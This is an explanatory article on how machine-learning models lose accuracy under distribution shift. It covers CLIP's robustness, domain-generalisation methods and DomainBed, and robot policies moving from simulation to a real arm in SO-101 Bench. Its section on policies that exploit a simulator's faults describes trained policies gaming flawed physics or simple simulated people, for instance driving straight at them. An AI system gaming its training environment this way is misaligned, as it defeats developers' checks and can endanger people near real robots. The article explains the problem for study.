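Pretraining sometimes increases effective robustness, which is target accuracy beyond what source accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, i.e. trained them further on the source data for each new task. Accuracy improved on both source and target. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, however, the networks stayed on the same line relating source to target accuracy as networks trained from scratch, so their effective robustness was about zero. On iWildCam they followed a different line. One conjecture is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a camera in a new position, as in iWildCam, but not with FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from above.

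The best-known gain came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions and released in 2021. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with a written description of each category, so it needs no labelled training examples for the task. This is called zero-shot use. OpenAI's paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compares CLIP with a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-101. Both were 76.2% accurate on the old ImageNet test set. On the new one, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 64.3%. Recht's formula predicts 64.4% for either, so CLIP's effective robustness was nearly six points. On sketches of the ImageNet categories, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 25.2%.

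The gain from large-scale pretraining depends on the benchmark. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version of its test set, and found them only slightly above the linear trend that relates models' accuracy on the two test sets. Ordinary ImageNet networks, applied zero-shot, exceeded the trend by more.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on new data than another model. A model with 60% accuracy on the old ImageNet test set and 52% on the new one would have an effective robustness of 5.6 points, but ResNet-101 would still get more of the new photos right. Zero-shot models have not been fitted to the source data, so they have had less opportunity to learn its peculiarities. A study cited by Miller and colleagues followed pretrained models through fine-tuning and found that their accuracy rose while their effective robustness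 declined.

Researchers disagree about why CLIP does so well. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested several explanations, including the size of the training set, the captions and the loss function, and concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the training images. But a diverse set of internet images is also likely to include some like those in the test sets, so a sketch that is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photos may not be for CLIP.

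Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned images. They removed the images most similar to the test images, until the closest remaining ones were about as similar as the closest ones in ImageNet. Models trained on the rest did worse on some benchmarks but still performed well overall, so close copies of the test images were not the main reason CLIP generalizes well.

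A year later, members of the same group removed whole styles from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They trained CLIP models only on natural photos and tested them on drawings and other renditions. This time they found that a significant part of CLIP's performance had come from training on examples of the test style. The two results are compatible, because removing only the sketches closest to the test images leaves many other sketches to learn from. CLIP does lose less accuracy than an ordinary ImageNet network on these benchmarks, but partly because it has seen more images like them in training.

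### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

This uncertainty is greater for language models, whose developers seldom disclose what they trained on. It disappears when researchers train a small model themselves. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to copy strings of zeros and ones up to 16 digits long. They then gave it longer strings of only zeros, and others identical except for a 1 at the end.

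At most lengths, the model still gave a high probability to each zero in the first kind of string. But the probability it gave to the final 1 fell so far as the strings grew longer that it would write a zero there instead. This mistake barely raises the average loss. Suppose the model correctly predicts the first 999 digits of a 1,000-digit string with near certainty, but gives the final 1 a probability of only 0.1%. The cross-entropy for that digit is 6.9, but the average over the whole string is 0.007, which is close to a perfect score of zero even though the copy is wrong.

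Training on longer strings would not completely fix this. In transformers of this kind, changing one symbol in a long input affects the output less as the input grows. Veličković and colleagues proved that if such a model can confidently copy one string at every length, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with a similarly low average loss. The proof does not show that such strings are common, and the researchers chose the strings in their experiment to produce the effect. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model, showed the same trend with more noise when asked to copy the same strings.

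Much larger models have improved quickly on tasks intended to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments where players must work out what to do, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.50% for leading models at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. The foundation treats this as the like-for-like figure. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context.

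The rise in these scores from 0.50% to 62.7% could mean that models have become better at unfamiliar tasks, that this kind of task has become more familiar to them, or both. The foundation does not publish the environments it uses for these scores, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. But developers can train a model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders cannot check whether they did because the training data are secret. A search for leaked items, like OpenAI's for SWE-bench Verified, cannot show how much practice a model has had with tasks of the same kind.

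## Can training methods prevent the loss?

At least part of CLIP's robustness comes from its training data. Researchers have also tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by changing the training method. What a method can achieve depends on the information it uses, which may be unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, a record of each training example's group, or data from several sources.

### Weighting the source images

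Suppose that hospital B sends its X-rays to the developers at hospital A, but without the radiologists' verdicts. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of image x at A and at B, and let L(x) be the classifier's expected loss on that image. Under covariate shift, an image has the same chance of showing pneumonia at both hospitals, so L(x) is also the same at both. The error at B is then

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) × L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x)

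The second sum is an average over A's images, with each image weighted by q(x)/p(x). Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each of A's labelled images by this ratio, and training minimises the weighted average. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the method in 2000.

The weight is the density ratio from the earlier example. It is 30 for portable images, which make up 2% of the images at A and 60% at B, and about 0.41 for the rest. The classifier misclassified about 100 portable images and 196 others among A's 10,000 test images. The weighted errors total 100 × 30 + 196 × 0.41, or about 3,080, which gives an error of 30.8%. This is the classifier's true error at B, and the calculation used no labels from B.

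Developers do not know p and q, but they can estimate their ratio by training a second classifier to tell A's images from B's. If its training set has equal numbers of images from each hospital, about 97% of the portable images in it come from B. The odds that a portable image comes from B are 0.60 to 0.02, which equals the weight of 30.

The estimate is much less precise than an ordinary one, because 60% of the total weight falls on only 200 images. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

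(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / (200 × 30² + 9,800 × 0.41²) ≈ 550

The 10,000 labelled images from A give about as precise a measurement of the error at B as 550 labelled images from B would. Weighting the training examples may also do little to improve a large network, because if the network can bring the loss on every example to nearly zero, the weighted average is nearly zero too, however the examples are weighted.

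The method fails when B contains kinds of images that A lacks. If 10% of B's images come from a type of machine that A never had, the weighted average covers only the other 90%, and it would be the same even if the classifier got every image from the new machine wrong.

### Making the hospitals indistinguishable

Domain-adversarial training also uses B's unlabelled images, but it changes the features that the network extracts. Ganin and colleagues published the best-known version in 2016. Each training step has four parts:

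1. The main body of the network turns images from both hospitals into lists of numbers, the features.
2. A label classifier predicts the verdicts for A's images from their features.
3. A second classifier predicts from the features which hospital each image came from.
4. Gradient descent improves both classifiers, but it changes the body of the network so as to lower the label classifier's loss and raise the second classifier's loss.

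If this works, the second classifier can only guess, and the divergence D in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues becomes small. The other term, the best joint error, may grow at the same time. Suppose 10% of A's patients and 30% of B's have pneumonia. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the label classifier must predict pneumonia equally often at both. A classifier that makes no mistakes at A therefore predicts pneumonia for 10% of B's patients, so it is wrong for at least 20% of B's patients.

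Matching features across hospitals can fail even when the disease is equally common at each. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, points out that the features of one source's positive examples may coincide with those of another's negative examples, and vice versa. If this happens when half the images at each hospital show pneumonia, the two hospitals' features match perfectly overall, yet the label classifier can be right about every image at hospital A and wrong about every image at hospital B. The paper proves that this cannot happen if the features match separately within each label, but checking that requires labels from the target.

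Methods of this kind were also tested on Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark, without being given any data from the new hospital. When it became harder to tell from the features which hospital an image came from, the features also became less useful for finding tumours at the new hospital.

### Adapting the model while it is in use

If no images from B are available in advance, developers can have the classifier adapt as the images arrive. In test-time adaptation, the model receives a batch of unlabelled inputs, changes its parameters slightly, makes its predictions, and goes on to the next batch. The usual loss requires labels, so the method needs a substitute. A common choice is the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model assigns most of the probability to one class.

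Confidence is a risky substitute for accuracy because a model that gives every X-ray the same verdict with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy, however many of those verdicts are wrong. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reports that some adapted models have collapsed to almost zero accuracy, often without any visible sign. The paper treats adaptation as a temporary measure and proposes an alarm to show when it has stopped working. The alarm uses the model's uncertainty to compute a lower bound on its average error since deployment, and goes off when this exceeds an upper bound on its error on the source data by more than a set tolerance.

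Users can choose the maximum probability of a false alarm in advance. This guarantee depends on the model's uncertainty continuing to separate its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use labelled source data to readjust the threshold for "uncertain" as the model changes, but without target labels they cannot fully check whether the separation holds.

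### Minimising the error of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs no data from the target. It does need a group label for each training example, such as the type of machine. While ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, group DRO solves

minimise over f: the maximum over groups g of R_g(f)

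where R_g(f) is the average loss on group g. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of the groups with the largest losses.

Suppose the developers can choose between the existing classifier, which misclassifies 50% of portable images and 2% of the others, and an alternative that misclassifies 10% and 4%. Ordinary training selects the existing classifier because its average error at A is 2.96%, compared with 4.12% for the alternative. Group DRO selects the alternative because its error on its worst group is 10%, compared with 50% for the existing classifier. At B, the alternative has an error of 7.6%, while the existing classifier has an error of 30.8%. The alternative's error cannot exceed 10% at any hospital with only these two kinds of image, provided its error on each kind stays the same.

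The result depends heavily on how the groups are defined. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test problem, Coloured MNIST, that illustrates this. A model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on the digit's shape has a 25% error rate. Each digit also has one of two colours, and colour predicts the label correctly for 90% of the digits in one training source and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the target.

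If the two sources are the groups, the colour rule has a worst-group error of 20% and the shape rule 25%. Group DRO therefore selects the colour rule, which has an error of 90% in the target. If the groups are instead "colour matches the label" and "colour does not match", the colour rule gets every digit in the second group wrong, so group DRO selects the shape rule. But developers can define the groups this way only if they already know about the shortcut. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a model that minimises the worst source error also satisfies the conditions for minimising some weighted average of the source errors. A shortcut that reduces error in every source also reduces every such average.

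### Searching for rules that hold in every source

Colour is more reliable in one training source than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Pooling and shuffling the data destroys this clue. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to exploit it. Let φ be the part of the model that extracts features, v the classifier that uses them, and R_e the loss on source e. IRM solves

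minimise over φ and v: Σ R_e(v∘φ), where v must be the best possible classifier on φ in every source

If the representation φ includes the colour, the best classifier v for the first source gives colour more weight than the best one for the second, so no single v is best for both. If φ keeps only the shape, the same v is best for both. IRM therefore uses only the shape and has a 25% error rate on both sources and the target.

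Solving this exactly is impractical, because for every candidate φ one would have to find the best classifier in each source. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimise over f: Σ [ R_e(f) + c × (slope of R_e(g × f) at g = 1)² ]

Here g multiplies all the model's outputs, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is not zero for some source, making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss there, so the model is not optimal for that source.

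Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that this test is much weaker than the original requirement. In their version of the problem, shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sources and 10% in the target. They calculated that, with unlimited training data, the squared loss in the target would be 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical form. The practical form does worst because its model relies on colour more than the ordinary one does. That model still passes the test, because its slope is zero in both training sources. Their figures imply that the slope is also zero in the target, so adding more sources of this kind would not expose the problem. All three models give the same yes-or-no answers, so they are wrong on the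 same 10% of cases and differ only in how confident they are.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has limits even in its ideal form. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with some stable features and others whose link to the label changes from source to source. For linear models, IRM finds the right rule if there are more sources than changing features. If each source is a hospital, developers would need data from at least 101 hospitals to handle 100 changing features. With no more sources than changing features, IRM's model uses changing features, and a model that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the right rule. For non-linear models, the paper proves that some models nearly satisfy the penalised objective and look correct on the training sources, but behave like ordinarily trained models on sources far from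 these. It does not prove that gradient descent would find such models.

### DomainBed

Each of these methods outperformed ordinary training in some published experiments, but research groups used different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. The published version compares fourteen methods on seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For each dataset, the researchers held back one source as the target and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per method and repeated the study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

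They also compared three ways to choose among the 20 combinations: testing them on held-out data from the training sources, on each training source left out in turn, or on labelled data from the target, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives the average target accuracy over all seven datasets for five methods. CORAL, a simple method related to domain-adversarial training, matches the averages and covariances of the features.

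| Method | Chosen on held-out source data | Chosen on a left-out source | Chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Their own results do not quite support this, since CORAL was 1.8 points ahead when they chose settings by testing on a source left out of training. They found none of the improvements statistically significant.

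IRM's largest gain came on Coloured MNIST, which its inventors had designed to demonstrate the method. With settings chosen on target data, IRM averaged 67.7% accuracy and ordinary training 57.8%. With settings chosen on held-out source data, IRM averaged 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. So IRM could avoid the shortcut, but developers without target labels would not have known which settings to use. Ye and colleagues later proposed choosing models that combine high held-out accuracy with features that vary little between sources, and reported that this picked more accurate models than the usual procedures did.

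Ordinary training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger pretrained network than some earlier studies had. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the five datasets of real images, more than any specialised method added to the overall average. They also warned that a negative result holds only for the setting tested, and questioned whether a network trained only on realistic photos should be expected to recognise cartoons.

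More recent comparisons report somewhat larger gains. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scores 83.8% on PACS and IRM scores 81.1%, while the newer methods Fishr and SAGM score 85.5% and 86.4%. However, DomainBed's ordinary training had already reached 85.5% on the same dataset, so differences in tuning can be as large as a new method's advantage. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats ordinary training on all five real datasets, but with settings chosen using target data.

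*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a method whose benefit depended on the test conditions. With the body of the network frozen, the method improved average accuracy on three datasets by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When the whole network was trained and photos were the target, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimization (IRM).

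The benchmark study *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) agrees with DomainBed that most earlier reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* offers its theorem about ordinary training on pooled sources as an explanation of the DomainBed results. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DomainBed's real datasets contain only four or six sources each, too few to compare methods on the worst ones. A method that protects against rare, severe shifts could therefore be valuable without raising the average score.

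### Retraining the last layer

If a network has already learned the reliable feature, changing its last layer can be enough. Galstyan and colleagues found that changing only the final classifier significantly improved accuracy on new sources, even with the simplest training methods.

To remove a shortcut this way, developers freeze everything except the last layer. They then collect a small labelled set in which the shortcut is equally common with every label, and fit a new last layer to it. In the earlier example of statistical skew, the corner mark agreed with the label on 90% of the images and received a weight of about 1.1. If it agrees on only half of the images, the same formula gives

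b = ½ × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

The classifier then relies only on the shadow and is correct even when the shadow has a fifth of its usual contrast. The balanced set can be small because the last layer has few parameters. In ResNet-50, it has about 2,000 weights per class, out of about 25 million parameters in the network.

This requires that someone has identified the shortcut and that the frozen features contain what the new task needs. The features often lack what is needed when the target looks very different. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, a model trained in the ordinary way with a frozen network recognised only 37.6% of the PACS sketches. In DomainBed, where the whole network was trained, the figure was 79.3%, though the network was also larger.

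### Careful fine-tuning

Training the whole network has its own risk, since fine-tuning can reduce a pretrained model's effective robustness. One cause is that a new last layer starts with random weights. The first gradient steps then change the pretrained features to suit a layer that does not yet work. A common precaution is to train the last layer alone first and the whole network afterwards. Another is to average the parameters before and after fine-tuning:

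θ = (1 − α) × θ_pretrained + α × θ_fine-tuned

With α between 0 and 1, the result keeps some of what the model learned from its broader data. Developers still have to choose α, and values close to 1 will tend to score best on held-out data from the source.

*ERM++* (2023) tested how much improving ordinary training could help. It made fuller use of the training data, chose the model's parameters more carefully and constrained how the weights changed. On five datasets, each with several sources, it improved on ordinary training by more than 5% and beat the best specialised methods of the time with less computation. The gain was larger than any method's average gain in DomainBed and did not require a new theory of invariance.

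### Collecting data from more sources

A developer can collect a million X-rays from three hospitals and still know little about how hospitals differ, just as repeated X-rays of one patient reveal little about how patients differ. Wang, Wu and Zhang proved in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that, in the worst case, the number of sources needed, such as hospitals, grows as 1/ε², where ε is the extra error a developer will accept on new sources. Halving that error then takes four times as many sources, even with unlimited examples from each.

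In another experiment, models were trained on Coloured MNIST with between 4 and 192 sources and tested on images whose colour was unrelated to the label. The highest achievable accuracy is 75% because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

| Number of sources | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
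| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training comes close to the maximum when there are enough sources, and the special methods add almost nothing. But the design favours this result, because the reliability of the colour was drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. Over many sources it therefore averages 50%, the same as in the target. Real hospitals may all share a shortcut that is absent elsewhere. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore recommends collecting sources that represent how the system tends to change.

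More examples without more variety may not help, as the earlier experiment with rotated photos of birds and cats showed. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained on sharp and slightly blurred photos, more data steadily reduced the error on moderately blurred photos but not on extremely blurred ones. They suggest calling a target out-of-distribution only if it is not a mixture of the training sources. The error on a mixture cannot exceed the error on the worst source. Selecting training examples that differed strongly from one another did better than their baseline, especially with large training sets.

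Data from the target distribution is not always the best training data. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves this, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. In the paper's construction, a secret key of n bits determines the labels. On almost all inputs, nobody without the key can predict the label in a reasonable time. On n special inputs, each label gives one bit of the key.

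If n is 100 and all inputs are equally likely in the target, the probability of drawing a special input is about 8 in 10²⁹. A learner trained on target data will practically never see one, and its predictions will be little better than guesses. Training only on the special inputs reveals the key, which lets the learner label almost everything correctly. With unlimited computing time, a learner could also succeed with target data by trying every key. The construction depends on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether the effect occurs in more natural problems.

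## What is lost when a robot trained in simulation meets the real world?

Robot developers rarely have much data from the target distribution, because collecting each example takes time on a physical robot. According to *robot startups are trying everything*, a September 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours of demonstrations. Figure, a humanoid robot company, used simulation to teach a robot to walk and reported collecting years of experience in a few hours. Many developers therefore train a policy (the model that maps a robot's observations to its next action) entirely in simulation and then install it on a real robot.

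They first test the policy on held-out episodes, which are simulated attempts from starting states that training did not use. Each episode takes so little compute that they can run a million, which narrows Hoeffding's margin to 0.14 percentage points. But all million episodes come from the simulator, so this precise estimate applies only to success in the simulator.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

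Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, define the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and the real environment. They describe both environments with the same components. At each step, the robot and its surroundings are in some state s. The sensors turn this state into an observation z, with probability O(z given s). The policy chooses an action a, and the state changes to s′ with probability T(s′ given s, a). A reward function R(s, a) scores what happens. The simulator has its own versions of O, T and R, and each can be wrong. For the dynamics, T, the survey measures the gap as

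G_dyn = E D( T_sim(· given s, a), T_real(· given s, a) )

where D is some measure of how much two distributions differ, and the average runs over the states and actions that occur in reality. The perception gap has the same form, with O in place of T. The table gives some typical differences, most of them from the survey.

| Part of the gap | What simulators often assume | What happens on a real robot |
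|---|---|---|
| What the robot observes | An ideal camera, with random noise of constant strength | Lens flare, images distorted by motion, depth readings missing at the edges of objects |
| How actions take effect | Motors deliver the requested force at once | Delays, play in the gears, hidden filters in the motor controller, a battery whose voltage drops under load |
| How objects respond | Rigid bodies with simplified shapes and known friction | Objects bend and slip, and parts wear out and warm up |
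| What earns a reward | The program knows every position and contact exactly | A person or a sensor has to judge the result |

The factors in the top two rows can greatly reduce performance on their own. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) used Atari video games, whose rules and scoring are the same in simulation and in the physical set-up. An agent trained in simulation then played on a separate computer, which it watched through a camera and controlled through an emulated keyboard. The paper reports that the agent's performance fell by 1,160% of the human level. (A loss above 100% is possible because agents can score many times as high as people.) Another agent, which trained through the physical set-up from the start, reached about 49% of the human level, so the camera and keyboard did not make the games unplayable.

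The performance gap is the resulting difference for one particular policy π:

G_perf = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J(π) is the expected total reward. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, J is simply the success rate. (The survey's version also gives later rewards less weight.)

A large reality gap can exist without a performance gap. If the simulated walls have the wrong colour, the error does not affect a policy that ignores the walls. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore say that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. But a single wrong number in the simulation, such as the weight of a plastic bin, can ruin an otherwise sound policy.

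Developers want high real-world performance, J_real. The gap between J_sim and J_real only indicates how far they can trust J_sim as an estimate of J_real. The survey states the objective of transfer as minimising this gap. Taken literally, this is the wrong objective, because a robot that never moves would meet it, with a success rate of zero in both simulation and the real world.

### Why walking transfers better than hammering

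When Figure installed its simulation-trained policy on a physical robot, the robot could walk. Nearly every company that makes humanoid robots now teaches them to walk this way, according to Understanding AI. Training in simulation has worked less well for hammering a nail. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to do this by trial and error. When they rewarded it only for driving in the nail, it learned nothing. When they also rewarded intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly, partly because the simulator did not model friction accurately. After 25 human demonstrations, it learned better technique in about six hours.

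In a later article in Understanding AI, Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says that in walking "the floor doesn't do anything". It stays where it is whatever the robot does, while a hammer turns and slips in the hand. This is a little too simple, because real floors can be slippery, soft or covered in debris, and a foot landing on the floor is a contact too. But the developers built the foot and know its shape and weight, and a robot that slips slightly can correct itself with its next step. If a hammer twists in the grip, the next blow is likely to go wrong as well.

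A small calculation shows why friction matters so much in grasping. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram hammer between two fingers. Friction has to carry the hammer's weight of 4.9 newtons, so each finger must press with a force N such that

2 × μ × N ≥ 4.9

where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator sets μ to 0.8, a force of 3.1 newtons is enough. If the real value is 0.4, it takes 6.1. A policy that has learned to press with 4 newtons never drops the hammer in simulation and always drops it in reality. So an error in a parameter need not produce a proportional error in the outcome, and nothing in the simulated results would warn the developers that the grip was close to failing.

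Measuring μ more carefully would help in this case, but the simulator's model of contact is itself an approximation. Simulators advance in small steps of time. At 240 steps per second, the rate in SO-101 Bench, a hammer moving at 5 metres per second travels about 2 cm between steps, and a real blow on a nail lasts much less than one step. The simulator therefore has to simplify the collision. Aljalbout and colleagues list the usual simplifications, which include reducing the touching surfaces to a few points and treating the contact as a spring with damping. These make the simulation fast, but they can produce forces that do not exist in reality and grasps that would not hold on a real robot.

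Simulators also simplify shapes. One common method wraps each object in the tightest surface that has no hollows. On a mug, this seals the opening and fills the gap inside the handle, so the simulated mug cannot hold coffee or hang from a hook. More accurate shapes take more computing time.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe where a rigid object is and which way it faces. A towel modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000, and its motion depends on how it stretches, folds and rubs against itself. Understanding AI gives a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon as further examples of things that nobody can yet simulate well enough to train a robot. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI expect great variety in simulation to overcome the reality gap, but they limited their own project to rigid and hinged objects and left insertion, cloth, rope,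 food and liquids as open problems.

### How errors compound

An image classifier that misreads one X-ray gets a fresh one next. A robot that nudges a cup has to carry on with the cup in its new position. Suppose a policy learned from demonstrations and chooses the wrong action in 1% of the steps of held-out demonstrations. If the errors are independent, the probability that it completes 100 steps without one is

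0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Assuming that mistakes are independent makes the policy look more reliable than it is. Skilled operators rarely nudge the cup, so the demonstrations contain few examples of what to do afterwards. Once the cup has been nudged, the policy may make mistakes far more than 1% of the time, and each one can take it further from its training data. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. An average of 37 of the 100 actions would then be wrong, compared with one if the policy always recovered immediately. The held-out error of 1% is accurate for states the demonstrators visited, but the policy's actions can lead it to other states.

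Errors accumulate over many steps in simulation too, but the reality gap makes this worse by raising the error rate at each step. If a policy errs in 0.1% of steps in simulation and 1% on the real robot, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error drops from 90% to 37%.

The total variation distance from the earlier discussion of hospitals gives a limit on the damage. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state and observation are within a distance ε of each other. One can then pair simulated runs with real ones so that the two stay identical at each step with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Over n steps, and with the same rule for success in both settings, this gives

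J_sim(π) − J_real(π) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 1% and n = 100, the real success rate could be up to 63 points lower. Usually even this limit cannot be guaranteed. If the simulator always puts an object a tenth of a millimetre from where it would really land, the two distributions never give the same position, so ε is 1 and the formula allows any drop in the success rate. Whether a tenth of a millimetre matters in practice depends on the task and the policy.

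Policies running on real robots must be recovering from many of their errors. In SO-101 Bench, policies act 30 times a second, or 900 steps in 30 seconds. If each step had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, only about one in 8,000 attempts of that length would succeed. But the best learned policy tested on the physical arm succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

Errors also accumulate over the stages of a task. *AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates simulated demonstrations of tasks in which the robot has to grip the right part of an object. To hang a mug on a hook, for example, it must hold the mug by the body and leave the handle free. One of the simulated tasks is to stack three cubes, which means picking up and placing two of them. The policy π0.5 picked up the first cube in 93% of attempts but placed the second in only 47%. If it had succeeded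 at each of the four stages 93% of the time, it would have placed the second cube in 75% of attempts. The last three stages instead averaged about 80% each. Placing a cube may be harder than lifting one, but a cube that lands slightly off-centre also makes a poor base for the next.

### Policies that exploit the simulator's faults

A simulator's faults can hurt a policy's real-world performance by chance, but training can also select for policies that exploit them. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of attempts both in simulation and in reality, while another relies on a fault in the simulated physics and succeeds in 95% of attempts in simulation but only 10% in reality. A training program that maximises J_sim will select the second policy, and so will developers who compare the two on held-out simulated episodes.

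A policy trained in simulation can learn to exploit faults in the simulator's physics. Testing it on new simulated episodes would not expose this, because they contain the same faults, although it would show if the best of fifty models had only been lucky. The problem is more like a shortcut in a photo collection, but a classifier can only use shortcuts that are already in its data. A policy that learns by trial and error generates its own data, so it can steer towards rare states in which the physics goes wrong. For instance, many simulators let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart. If the push is too strong, a policy may learn to fling an object towards its target by pressing it into the table. Longer training gives the policy more chances to find such a trick.

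Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can perform excellently in simulation this way and then endanger the real robot and anyone near it. The flaw can also lie in how the simulator models people. Simulated people usually move in fixed patterns and react in simple ways, so if they always step aside, a policy can learn to drive straight at them. The awkward hammer grip is a milder case from an actual experiment, but the evidence is thin because Understanding AI says only that the grip probably would not work in real life.

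Policies that copy demonstrations have less opportunity to exploit a simulator's faults, because their training does not reward them for succeeding in the simulator. They can still inherit habits that only work in simulation. For example, if people record demonstrations by steering a simulated arm, and the simulated bin is so heavy that bumping it has no consequences, the people have no reason to avoid it, and the policy can learn to bump it too.

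### SO-101 Bench

Measuring the performance gap requires running the same policy on the same tasks in simulation and in the real world, which few studies do. SO-101 Bench (Hickok, October 2026) did this with the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok built a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings from a scan of the room, and modelled many of the objects on photos of real ones. The arm is instructed to put one or four objects into a bin, place an object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction.

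Four of the five policies were vision-language-action models, fine-tuned only on demonstrations that people had recorded in the simulator. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote code to move the arm and used one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each policy attempted each of 45 object arrangements once in simulation and once on the real table. Hickok matched the arrangements by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects onto the overhead camera's view and placing the real objects accordingly. The model weights were identical in both settings, and the training data did not include the real room.

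| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% (38 of 45) | 64% (29 of 45) | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% (30) | 53% (24) | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% (25) | 24% (11) | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% (22) | 18% (8) | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% (11) | 16% (7) | 9 points |

Every policy did better in simulation than in reality. In 57 of the 225 pairs of attempts, the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality. MolmoAct2, the worst policy, had the smallest performance gap because its success rate was already low in simulation.

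The largest single drop came from GR00T, which put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of the nine real ones. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so it moved more easily. Under the rules, an attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. The agent knocked the bin in five of its 16 real-world failures.

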